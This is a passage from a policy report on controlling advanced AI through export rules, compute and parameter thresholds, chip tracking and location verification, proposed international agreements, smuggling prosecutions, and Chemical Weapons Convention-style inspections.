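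Industry complained that the entry described a common technique, and developers do routinely standardise images before training a network on them. Security researchers had similarly objected that Wassenaar's 2013 entry on intrusion software covered their ordinary work. The entry on image software was also easy to avoid. A programmer could take software outside the description by removing its graphical interface, without making it less useful to an intelligence agency. The entry also did not cover a file of trained weights.

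The Australia Group has a better-designed control on software for nucleic acid synthesizers, which are machines that make DNA or RNA to order. The group already listed synthesizers and assemblers that are at least partly automated and can produce continuous strands of more than 1,500 bases, with an error rate below 5 per cent, in a single run. In 2021 it added software that is designed for those machines and can design and build functional genetic elements from digital sequence data. BIS added the same control to US rules that October.

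Exporters can apply this entry fairly easily because it depends on a machine with measurable performance, but that also limits its usefulness for AI. The entry does not cover a biological model that proposes a dangerous sequence but was not designed for a listed synthesizer. The model's user could send the sequence to a commercial DNA supplier without ever owning a synthesizer.

### The US AI Diffusion Rule

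In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to control general-purpose models directly through its AI Diffusion Rule. The rule regulated the worldwide spread of AI models and large clusters of advanced chips, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025). It required a licence to export the weights of a closed model, one whose developer has not published them, if its training compute exceeded 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP). A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would need about a month to perform that many.

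The rule exempted open-weight models, however much compute their developers had used to train them. It also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model, since there is little point in restricting exports of a model when anyone can download a better one. Companies based in certain allied countries could receive controlled weights without an individual licence, subject to conditions.

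The exemption for open weights was consistent with the usual treatment of published information. Oddly, though, it meant that a company might need a licence to send a powerful model to one trusted customer abroad but would not need one to release the same model to the whole world.

Accounts of the rule's legal status differ because the government announced a repeal without carrying it out at once. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. Two days before that date, BIS announced the rule's "rescission", told its officers not to enforce it, and said a formal notice would follow. Quartz (2026) describes a decision not to enforce the rule, while other accounts say the government rescinded it. A press release cannot repeal a published regulation, so the rule's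 text remained even though it had stopped operating in practice.

The announcement left it unclear whether a 2023 licence requirement for chips still applied to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS confirmed only on 31 May 2026 that it did, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains.

A further BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It "restores prior license requirements" for advanced chips going to China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The restoration suggests that the Diffusion Rule's text on chips had formally remained in place until then. It is less clear whether the November rule also deleted the entry for model weights.

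It is therefore most accurate to say that BIS announced the rescission of the model-weight control and does not enforce it. If the entry is still in the regulations, a later administration could revive it by changing its enforcement policy. The government can also control models by other means. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department extends export controls to advanced AI models* (2026) describes a licence requirement that the government imposed by letter on two Anthropic models in June 2026. A Shenzhen trade office's weekly bulletin (2026) listed the order as withdrawn by early July.

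### China's Announcement No. 48

China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48 on 16 October 2026. Part of it is already in force and part is a draft. The draft would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports (Ministry of Commerce, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 concern solar power and 5 concern biomedicine. The draft would prohibit the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26.

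The part in force is a duty to register. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register with the Ministry of Commerce before they do any of the following with a technology on the draft list:

- transfer its ownership abroad, for example by selling a patent
- license it for use abroad
- let its owner, or whoever actually controls it, become a foreign entity

The duty covers transfers already under way on that date. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, and report the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value.

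DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese developers, have already registered and have since released models openly and licensed them abroad, according to *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?* (2026) by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) calls this registration an approval, but the announcement itself requires only registration.

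The condition about foreign control reflects a recent case. Rong Zhihui (2026) describes in *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* how the makers of Manus, an AI agent developed in China, moved their headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to sell the company to Meta. Chinese authorities prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that the deal was over. A sale of this kind can transfer a technology without anyone sending a file across a border, so a list of items does not cover it unless the rules also apply to changes of ownership.

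Rong also sets out the draft's technical thresholds. Any one of the conditions in the middle column would be enough to require a licence.

| Technology | Licence required | Export prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Training on "important data"; at least 10^26 FLOP; at least 2 trillion parameters; or capability in the world's top ten | Training on China's "core data" |
| AI agents: planning | Chains of 20 or more subtasks, with 80% accuracy in dividing up the task and 90% success on subtasks | High-performance agents specially or mainly for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work |
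| AI agents: cooperation | 60 or more agents at once, taking no more than twice as long as a single agent, with 85% consistency | As above |
| AI agents: tools | 200 or more outside tools, with 90% accuracy in choosing among them and 90% success in combining three or more | As above |
| Cyber tools | AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code |

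Parameters are roughly the model's weights. "Core data" and "important data" are categories in Chinese data-security law, and core data are the more sensitive. The draft would control a model trained on either kind, regardless of its size.

The exemptions are broad. CCTV News's *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on the Catalogue* (2026) says that companies do not export model technology when they offer hosted access through programming interfaces, apps and websites, or when they put a lightweight version on a user's own device. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad is an export, but the company can get an automatic licence if it uses its own overseas cloud or the risk is similarly low.

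The draft does not cover models that are already public. Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026) adds that developers who publish models in future can get automatic licences. These licences give the ministry a record of each release but do little to restrict it.

Rong's examples show how much the exemption for published models matters. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters, but the open versions of Kimi and Qwen would face no real restriction. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and ranks in the top ten, would also be exempt because DeepSeek has published the weights. Only ERNIE 5.0, a closed model, would clearly need a licence. The American rule would have favoured publication in the same way.

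The ministry's reasons partly resemble those behind Resolution 1540. Its spokesperson warns that non-State actors could obtain AI that writes malicious code and use it against critical infrastructure, and says the controls should help keep AI under human control. But the same draft covers methods of making polysilicon for solar panels. Solar technology does have uses in defence and space, as the ministry argues, but protecting a leading Chinese industry seems at least as likely a motive. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the AI controls as protecting tools that Beijing considers vital to national security and to its competition with Washington.

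The public comment period closed on 15 November. The announcement sets no date for a final list, and the duty to register continues until a revised catalogue takes effect. The previous revision went out for comment in January 2025 and became final that July. The Ministry of Commerce's 2025 notice adjusting the catalogue states that the revision applied from the day of publication, so companies cannot count on a transition period this time.

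### Training compute as a threshold

The American rule and the Chinese draft both use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Regulators like this measure because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, from the number of chips and how long they will run. The threshold does not depend on anyone's intentions, and it exempts small companies and most universities without naming them.

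Its weakness is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate continues, the compute needed after *t* years to match a model that originally took 10^26 FLOP is:

C(t) = 10^26 / 6^t

The compute needed to match the original model would then fall to about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. After about 15 months, a developer could match it with a tenth of the compute, and the new model would be far below the threshold.

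The sixfold figure is an estimate of general progress, and efficiency in a particular dangerous skill could improve faster or slower. Still, the threshold has already lost much of its value. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published by Anthropic in December 2026, that most Claude models released that year took under 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A control that starts at 10^26 FLOP does not apply to such models. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high. Officials who rely on outside estimates could therefore misjudge which models exceed a threshold.

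Regulators could lower the threshold every year to keep up. To cover the same capability after two years, they would have to set it at about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 of the chips described earlier could perform in under three months. Far more organisations can obtain 1,000 chips than 100,000. The control would then apply to many more developers, most of them doing nothing dangerous, and would be harder to enforce against each of them.

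China's draft partly deals with this problem by using alternatives. The parameter count can catch models that the compute test misses, as a standard approximation for training compute shows:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, or piece of text, and D is the number of tokens in training. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. This is less than a tenth of the compute threshold, but the model meets the parameter threshold exactly.

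However, developers can easily manipulate parameter counts. They could stop at 1.9 trillion parameters, or train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Size is also only loosely related to danger, since a modest model trained on biological data may be more useful to a weapon-maker than a much larger one designed to write advertisements.

### Measuring capability instead

It seems more sensible to control AI models based on what they can do. Many ordinary list entries work this way. A DNA synthesizer, for example, is controlled based on how long a strand it can make and how accurately, not how much it cost to develop.

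China's "top ten" condition measures capability, but only relative to other models. A model would stop meeting it once ten better ones existed, even if its own abilities had not changed. That suits a government trying to protect its lead, but it makes less sense for non-proliferation, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen does not become safer when better models are released. The condition also depends on the choice of ranking, and a model can rank highly for its mathematics or prose without being much use for weapons.

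The thresholds for agents avoid the first difficulty by using fixed levels of performance. They are still general measures, so an agent that books travel could meet them as easily as one that attacks a power station. Whether an agent reaches "90 per cent success on subtasks" also depends on which subtasks are tested, and a developer that wants to avoid a licence has a reason to choose hard ones.

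The draft's entries on malicious code and vulnerability discovery are closer to what non-proliferation needs, because they name the dangerous function. An equivalent biological entry might cover models that substantially help a person without specialist training make a listed pathogen. To apply it, a government would need agreed tests, experts who could run them safely, and access to the model before release. Testers would also have to repeat the tests after significant retraining, which can give a model new abilities.

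Capability tests take much longer than checking whether a model exceeds a compute threshold, and they can miss abilities that a skilled user later brings out. Compute is therefore still useful for deciding which models to test first, provided regulators do not treat every model below the threshold as safe. Developers could also report efficiency gains and specialised training data, which would help officials find smaller models worth testing.

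The drafting of the Chinese list suggests that governments can revise technical criteria fairly quickly. Two lawyers who took part in the discussions told Yuyuan Tantian that the conditions in some AI entries kept changing to keep up with the industry in the few months between the first draft and the published one. The ministry also promises to remove technologies from the catalogue as they become outdated. A government can move this fast when it alone controls the list, but a supplier group would have to negotiate each revision among all its members.

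### Controlled information in a model's answers

Even a good control-list entry for model weights does not cover controlled information in a model's outputs. Someone abroad could ask a hosted model how to coordinate the five axes of a listed tape-laying machine, the kind used to build missile structures. The weights would stay on the provider's computers, but the answer might contain technology that an engineer would need a licence to email abroad.

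The legal status of a model's answer depends partly on where the information came from. The public-domain exemption applies if the model repeats a published manual, but a confidential document in its training data does not become exempt merely because a chatbot can reproduce it. The model might also combine several harmless sources to work out a method that no person has ever written down, and that method could still be "required" technology.

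It is also unclear who the exporter is. In 2009 guidance on cloud computing, BIS treated the customer, not the company renting out the computers, as the exporter of data the customer produced on them. That makes sense if the customer supplies the designs and the provider supplies only processing power. It fits AI less well, because the provider's model may give the customer controlled information that the customer did not have.

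The US "deemed export" rule raises the problem inside the United States too, because a provider usually does not know its users' nationalities. Catch-all controls would apply if the provider knew that a user wanted the answer for a weapons programme, but few users would say so.

A company that retrains a model on its own controlled drawings knows what information it has added, and it can restrict the model to the employees who may see the drawings. It should also assume that the new weights may contain controlled technology, because a user can sometimes get a model to reproduce parts of its training data.

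China's draft also leaves some of this unsettled. It exempts hosted access from the controls on model technology, but that exemption does not obviously cover a different restricted technology that a model's answer could describe, such as a process for making advanced solar cells. Officials cannot license a public chatbot's millions of answers one at a time, so in practice the provider has to decide which requests its model should refuse.

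## Monitoring the supply of chips and computing power

Some researchers would control the chips used to train AI models rather than the code, because model files are so easy to copy. The United States has required licences to export the best chips to China since October 2022, and in early December 2026 Congress was close to passing three bills that would go further. Researchers have also drafted agreements that would treat AI chips roughly as the nuclear regime treats enriched uranium.

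### Why people compare chips to enriched uranium

The chip industry is even more concentrated than the nuclear equipment industry. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) counts 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, but only one to three companies at many steps in making an AI chip.

The American company Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, though Google and Amazon design their own. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of these chips and, by common estimates, about nine-tenths of the most advanced processors of any kind. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply almost all of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. The Dutch company ASML is the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

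The main suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a few friendly governments could set the rules together. They could also leave out most of the electronics industry. Belfield estimates that state-of-the-art AI chips make up under 1 per cent of high-end chips, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

Large installations are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. An Nvidia H100, the chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing capacity, draws up to 700 watts. A hundred thousand of them can draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling, which is about the average demand of 60,000 American homes.

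*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. It cites a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute used on a model and its scores on standard tests, and compares this to the relationship between the amount of fissile material in a bomb and its yield. The relationship is weaker for compute, because physics fixes how much uranium a bomb needs, whereas the compute needed for a given capability falls every year as training methods improve. Chips are also harder to monitor than uranium because they give off no radiation, and the same chip can run a hospital's booking system or train a model on pathogens.

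Chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect, because they are harder to stockpile. Uranium-235 lasts for hundreds of millions of years, while a chip is outdated within a few. A country that cannot buy new chips soon falls behind, so the threat of cutting off supplies gives exporters some leverage.

### Three designs for a chip regime

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement builds on that threat. It copies Article III of the NPT, which makes nuclear supplies conditional on safeguards. Parties to the new agreement could not export large quantities of state-of-the-art chips to a state until an International AI Agency had found that it complied with the agency's safeguards on training. A state that failed could comply later and start buying again. Belfield would build the system in four phases:

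1. Every chip gets a unique identity, and a registry records each transfer from the factory to destruction. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start it.
2. Suppliers keep a chain of custody, so that the last recorded holder answers for a missing chip. Auditors check the records at random.
3. Manufacturers build security features into the chips, such as location checks and limits on how many chips can work together.
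4. Members withhold chips from countries that stay outside the agency.

Belfield accepts that this would encourage smuggling and efforts to train with less compute. It would also divide states into haves and have-nots, as the NPT does, and large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it. China might see it as another hostile measure. Belfield replies that American export controls exist anyway, and that the agreement would at least give China a way to have them loosened.

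Hendrycks and colleagues instead propose non-proliferation measures to keep chips from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, while the great powers deter one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. A seller would apply for a licence that names the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Companies with a good record could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move. Officers would visit data centres to compare the chips with the declared inventory, and use tamper-evident cameras to monitor them between visits. They would also verify the disposal of old chips, so that nobody could declare a working chip broken and sell it.

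The three argue that China has a reason to cooperate with this version because it would not want terrorists to have the chips either. They point to the Nunn–Lugar programme, under which the United States helped secure Russia's uranium and chemical weapons after the Soviet collapse.

The strictest design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Its *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The threshold for the ban is a hundredth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the American and Chinese export rules. Models already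 in public use exceed it, including DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

To enforce this limit, the parties would have to know where nearly all the chips are:

- Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that is open to inspection.
- Within 120 days each party would hand over a register of these clusters, with locations, quantities and serial numbers where available, and then update it at least every 90 days.
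- Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval.
- Monitors would follow new chips from fabrication to installation, and a factory that they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Belfield can largely ignore old chips because the Secure Chips Agreement works by denying states the newest generation, which they need to keep up. But Scher and colleagues want to enforce an absolute ceiling, which old chips can still help someone exceed. They would therefore track down the existing stock, which is much harder than registering new production.

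Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes monitoring the amount of computation as well as the hardware. Chip custodians would report the figures to a national and an international agency, and later the hardware would report them directly. The international agency could lower the limit on computation as algorithms improved.

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist, but their draft is still useful because it gives numbers that readers can check.

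### What 16 chips can do

An H100 can perform 989 × 10^12 operations a second at 16-bit precision, a common number format for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40 per cent of that speed is a reasonable assumption. Sixteen of them then deliver:

16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP per second

10^24 ÷ (6.3 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

An owner who stayed just under the threshold would need five years to reach the banned level, by which time the model would be badly out of date. Scher and colleagues estimate two years, assuming that the owner uses 8-bit numbers, which double the chips' speed, and runs the chips at 50 per cent of their capacity. The same cluster would reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, in about a week.

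Two years is long enough to deter most people, but the margin shrinks as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, about five chips will do next year what 16 do now. Their agreement would therefore also ban some AI research, which they admit is normally a bad idea.

Finding such small clusters would be difficult. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and draw 11 kilowatts, as much as a home charger for an electric car. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to be quite difficult below 100. A satellite would show nothing unusual at a site near the threshold, so inspectors would have to rely on sales records, police work and informers.

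### Checks from the factory to the data centre

Most of these measures are still proposals. The table shows how things stood on 9 December 2026.

| Stage | In force in the United States | In a bill before Congress | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | Export controls on advanced chip-making machines | MATCH Act: tighter limits on selling and servicing the machines | A registry of every AI chip; monitors in factories |
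| Export | Licences for advanced chips | AI Overwatch Act: no sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | Exports only to states with certified AI safeguards |
| Location | No general requirement | Chip Security Act: location or inventory checks abroad | Chips that disable themselves in the wrong country |
| Cloud customers | A November 2026 rule aimed at remote access | AI Overwatch Act: limits on remote use by Chinese firms; Cloud Security Act: voluntary reports of misuse | Regular usage reports to auditors or an international agency |
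| Inspection | Checks on foreign buyers by US officials | Chip Security Act: audits, as one option | International inspection of all large clusters |

The MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts are all in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of that bill on 8 December. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so the three measures have a good chance of becoming law. But Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure removed from the 2025 bill.

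**Production and export.** A registry would begin at the factory because the manufacturer knows how many chips it has made. This gives auditors a starting count, which they lack for chips already sold. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the act would give allied countries 150 days to align their rules, and that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. An earlier version would have banned such servicing.

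Washington decides case by case whether to license sales to China of the H200, a chip one generation behind Blackwell. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department has also announced a licence requirement for shipments to five more countries, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. Because a licence shows only where the buyer promised to put the chips, officials need another way to find out where they went.

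**Location checks.** The best-developed method is to measure how long a chip takes to answer. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the reply time sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ 200 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that answers a server in Frankfurt within 4 milliseconds is at most 400 kilometres away. If smugglers have moved it to China, about 8,000 kilometres away, the reply will take at least 80 milliseconds. (Belfield puts the difference at a few microseconds, which is far too small.) The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away but cannot make the signal travel faster. To cheat, the owner would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in another machine near Frankfurt.

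Hendrycks and colleagues expect a chip's location to be accurate to within tens to hundreds of kilometres. That is usually enough to identify the country, but it might not distinguish a data centre in northern Vietnam from one just across the Chinese border. They suggest that a chip in the wrong place could disable itself, or that every chip could need regular authorisation to keep working. They do not expect such features to be perfectly secure.

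The Chip Security Act does not require this method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version a House committee passed in March, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism". Periodic audits at the buyer's premises would qualify. Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that audits should be random or at very short notice, because an owner who knows the date can move the chips beforehand. The objection is sound, and the department could address it in the detailed rules.

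In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not put this in writing, but on 30 November it announced that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which Faisal describes as able to track processors for US government audits. That makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for inventory.

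**Cloud customers.** A chip's location does not show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent chips in another country and train a model there without importing any hardware. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) explains that when two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act in June, American export controls restricted the sale of chips but did not adequately address their rental. BIS has since issued the remote-access rule that took effect on 19 November, and the AI Overwatch Act would add to it.

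The Cloud Security Act would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department but would not require it. A stronger rule would require them to identify their customers, as banks must, and to report very large training jobs. Cloud companies can easily spot these jobs from their billing records, because each one occupies thousands of chips for weeks. Finding out who owns the customer is harder, since a front company can rent chips as easily as it can buy them.

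American officials already visit some foreign buyers to check that the goods are there. International inspectors would also want to know how the chips had been used, and could adapt the IAEA's nuclear material accounting to find out. The computing a site could have performed, minus its declared jobs and idle time, should equal zero.

Small errors matter in such accounts. A site with 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent use performs about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a 90-day reporting period. An error of little more than 3 per cent in its records would amount to 10^24 FLOP, enough to hide an entire banned training run. Inspectors would therefore need direct checks as well. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, because a chip busy with an undeclared job may not answer in time. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work.

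Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors at the sites, because they think secure monitoring built into the chips needs another two to five years of development.

### Smuggled chips

Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found the diversion of chips to be relatively small, but American prosecutors now allege much more. Faisal's *US Charges Three Men Over Alleged $2.5 Billion Nvidia Server Diversion* (2026) reports that an indictment unsealed on 8 December 2026 accuses three men of conspiring to send servers worth about $2.5 billion to China. The servers reportedly contained Nvidia's B200 and H200 chips. AP's *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that one of the men, a Chinese electronics executive, allegedly acted for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

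At the H100 price given by Scher and colleagues, $2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 chips. This is a rough estimate because the servers held newer chips and many other parts. The servers also allegedly went to more than one customer, so they probably do not form a single cluster. But 80,000 H100s working together could perform 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks, so a loss on this scale matters even for training the largest models.

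Faisal's *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) describes four other federal cases, filed between November 2025 and October 2026, that involve about $974 million of chips and servers. Prosecutors have charged eleven people, and two have pleaded guilty. Front companies bought the hardware legally from American suppliers, the paperwork named buyers who never received it, and brokers in South-East Asia sent it on to China. One of the front companies was a Florida estate agency. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports an arrest in a case involving more than $300 million of servers, which may be one of the four.

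No court has tested most of these accusations, and prosecutions cannot show how much smuggling goes unnoticed. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, so the controls on first sale clearly have not kept all of the chips out.

The cases also support tracking, because the chips disappeared after a lawful sale, when a registry or a location check would apply. Ordinary inspection looks less dependable. In the Super Micro case, named after the American server maker where the accused worked, prosecutors say the group used fake equipment to mislead an American inspector (Choudhury, 2026, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*). An inspector who counts boxes can miss dummy servers, but they would fail a cryptographic challenge because they have no chip to answer it.

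### Many small sites, and finished models

Chip monitoring works best when a developer needs one enormous data center, which is not always the case. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines spread over three continents. Training it on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is far below the frontier but six times the level at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring.

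Suppose someone set up 100 sites with 15 H100s each. Every site would be under the threshold, but together the 1,500 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in 20 days at 40 per cent use. If slow connections between the sites cut the chips' speed to a quarter, the same computation would still take only about 11 weeks.

The draft agreement treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, so the network would be illegal. It also limits the memory at each unmonitored site, which restricts the size of the model because in many methods of distributed training each site keeps a full copy. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so 15 H100s, with 1,200 gigabytes between them, could hold a model of around 75 billion parameters. Developers can partly get round this limit by dividing the model between sites, but that slows training. Inspectors would still have to find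 the sites, each of which looks like a small office but uses a lot of electricity.

Running a finished model takes much less hardware than training it. Training OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, according to the figures Scher and colleagues use. Sixteen H100 chips running at 40 per cent utilisation would need 25 years to do that much computation. The model's weights, stored at about half a byte each, take up about 60 gigabytes, which fits in the 80 gigabytes of memory on a single H100. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each would fit on 16 H100s.

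A group that obtained the weights of a dangerous model could run it on hardware that none of these proposals would require it to declare. The group could not serve millions of users or run thousands of copies at once, which limits some dangers, such as large automated cyberattacks, but a few people designing a pathogen would not need that many copies. Scher and colleagues accept that controls on training have to take effect before anyone trains such a model, and that controls on running models would be more invasive. They would also ban further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP, since many of the weights are already public.

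### Tracking software and models

If the weights matter this much, regulators might try to track them directly. Software companies already have tools for tracking digital products through a supply chain, such as the software bill of materials, which lists the components in a program. When researchers revealed a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging component, in December 2021, organisations with these lists could quickly find which of their systems contained the component. Auditors can also check code for known flaws, and AI developers publish documentation of a model's training data, tests and limitations.

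A similar record for an AI system would name the original model, the data sets and each later round of training. It could also include a cryptographic hash of every file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. A hospital that receives a model can recalculate the hash, and if the result differs from the published one, the file has changed. If researchers later find a hidden flaw in the original model, a regulator can use the records to trace the products built on it.

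These methods protect honest users from bad components but are much less useful against someone who wants the model for a weapon. A stolen copy has the same hash as the original, and a thief will not register it. If the thief changes a single weight, the hash changes completely, and a search for the original hash will miss the file. An auditor also cannot reliably discover what a model can do by reading its weights as one would read a program, so the documentation largely depends on what the developer chose to test and disclose.

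Records about models become more useful when inspectors can compare them with records about hardware. If a developer's documentation gives a model's training compute as 5 × 10^23 FLOP, but the data centre's logs show eight times as much for that job, an inspector has found a false declaration without examining the model itself.

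## Giving AI companies duties within the regime

An inspector can check a developer's declarations only if a law gives inspectors access to the developer's records. Treaties and Security Council resolutions bind states, so they do not directly give anyone access to a company's records. Governments can reach companies through national laws that a treaty requires, inspections that a state consents to, or voluntary commitments by companies.

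The Chemical Weapons Convention uses both national law and inspection. It requires every member state to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids the state to do, and to back this with criminal penalties. As with Resolution 1540, the weakness is that each parliament has to pass the laws. Two decades after the convention took effect in 1997, more than a third of member states still lacked laws covering all its main requirements.

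Inspections also need national law, because a company is not a party to the treaty and could otherwise keep inspectors out. If an American chemical company refuses to admit international inspectors, the US government can ask a judge for a warrant.

Companies can make voluntary commitments within weeks, without a treaty or legislation, but they can usually withdraw them just as fast. If a company breaks a commitment, a regulator can act only if some other law applies, such as a ban on misleading investors.

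### How inspectors check the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that international inspectors can work inside private companies. It sorts chemicals by how useful they are for weapons and how much industry needs them. A plant's duties depend on how much of these chemicals it handles in a year.

| Category | Example | Declaration above | Routine inspection above |
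|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: few peaceful uses | Sarin | 100 grams for most research and medical uses | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2: some industrial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 tonne for most; 1 or 100 kilograms for the most toxic | 10 tonnes for most; 10 kilograms or 1 tonne for the most toxic |
| Schedule 3: large-scale industrial use | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
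| Other organic chemicals | Many solvents and pesticides | 200 tonnes, or 30 for one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

Suppose a company makes 25 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year for ink manufacturers. It reports the amount to its government, which must pass it to the convention's inspectorate, the OPCW, within 90 days of the end of the year. Because the plant makes more than 10 tonnes a year, OPCW inspectors can visit it with 48 hours' notice and stay for up to four days. They tour the plant, compare its production records with its purchases and sales, and check that the equipment suits the declared process. They can also take samples to look for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals.

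Plants in the two lower categories get five days' notice and a one-day visit. Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 industry inspections a year, and nearly 5,000 sites were eligible, so an average site could expect one roughly every 20 years. Plants that handle the more dangerous chemicals are inspected much more often.

A party that suspects cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site, declared or not, in another party's territory. No state did so in the convention's first 25 years, probably because a mistaken public accusation would be embarrassing.

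The convention has a separate annex on confidential information. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements, and a company can cover equipment or switch off screens unrelated to the inspection, provided it answers the inspectors' questions another way. The inspectors' portable instruments can analyse a sample in a "blinded" mode, which reports only matches with a library of relevant chemicals, so inspectors can check for a nerve agent without learning the formula of the company's new pesticide.

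AI inspectors could borrow this idea. A government inspector could test a model on the developer's computers, using questions about pathogens that the developer has not seen, and record only whether the model exceeds an agreed limit. The developer would not have to hand over the weights. States would have to negotiate the limit first, though, because no list of dangerous AI capabilities is as settled as the chemical definition of sarin.

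### Why the chemical industry supported inspections

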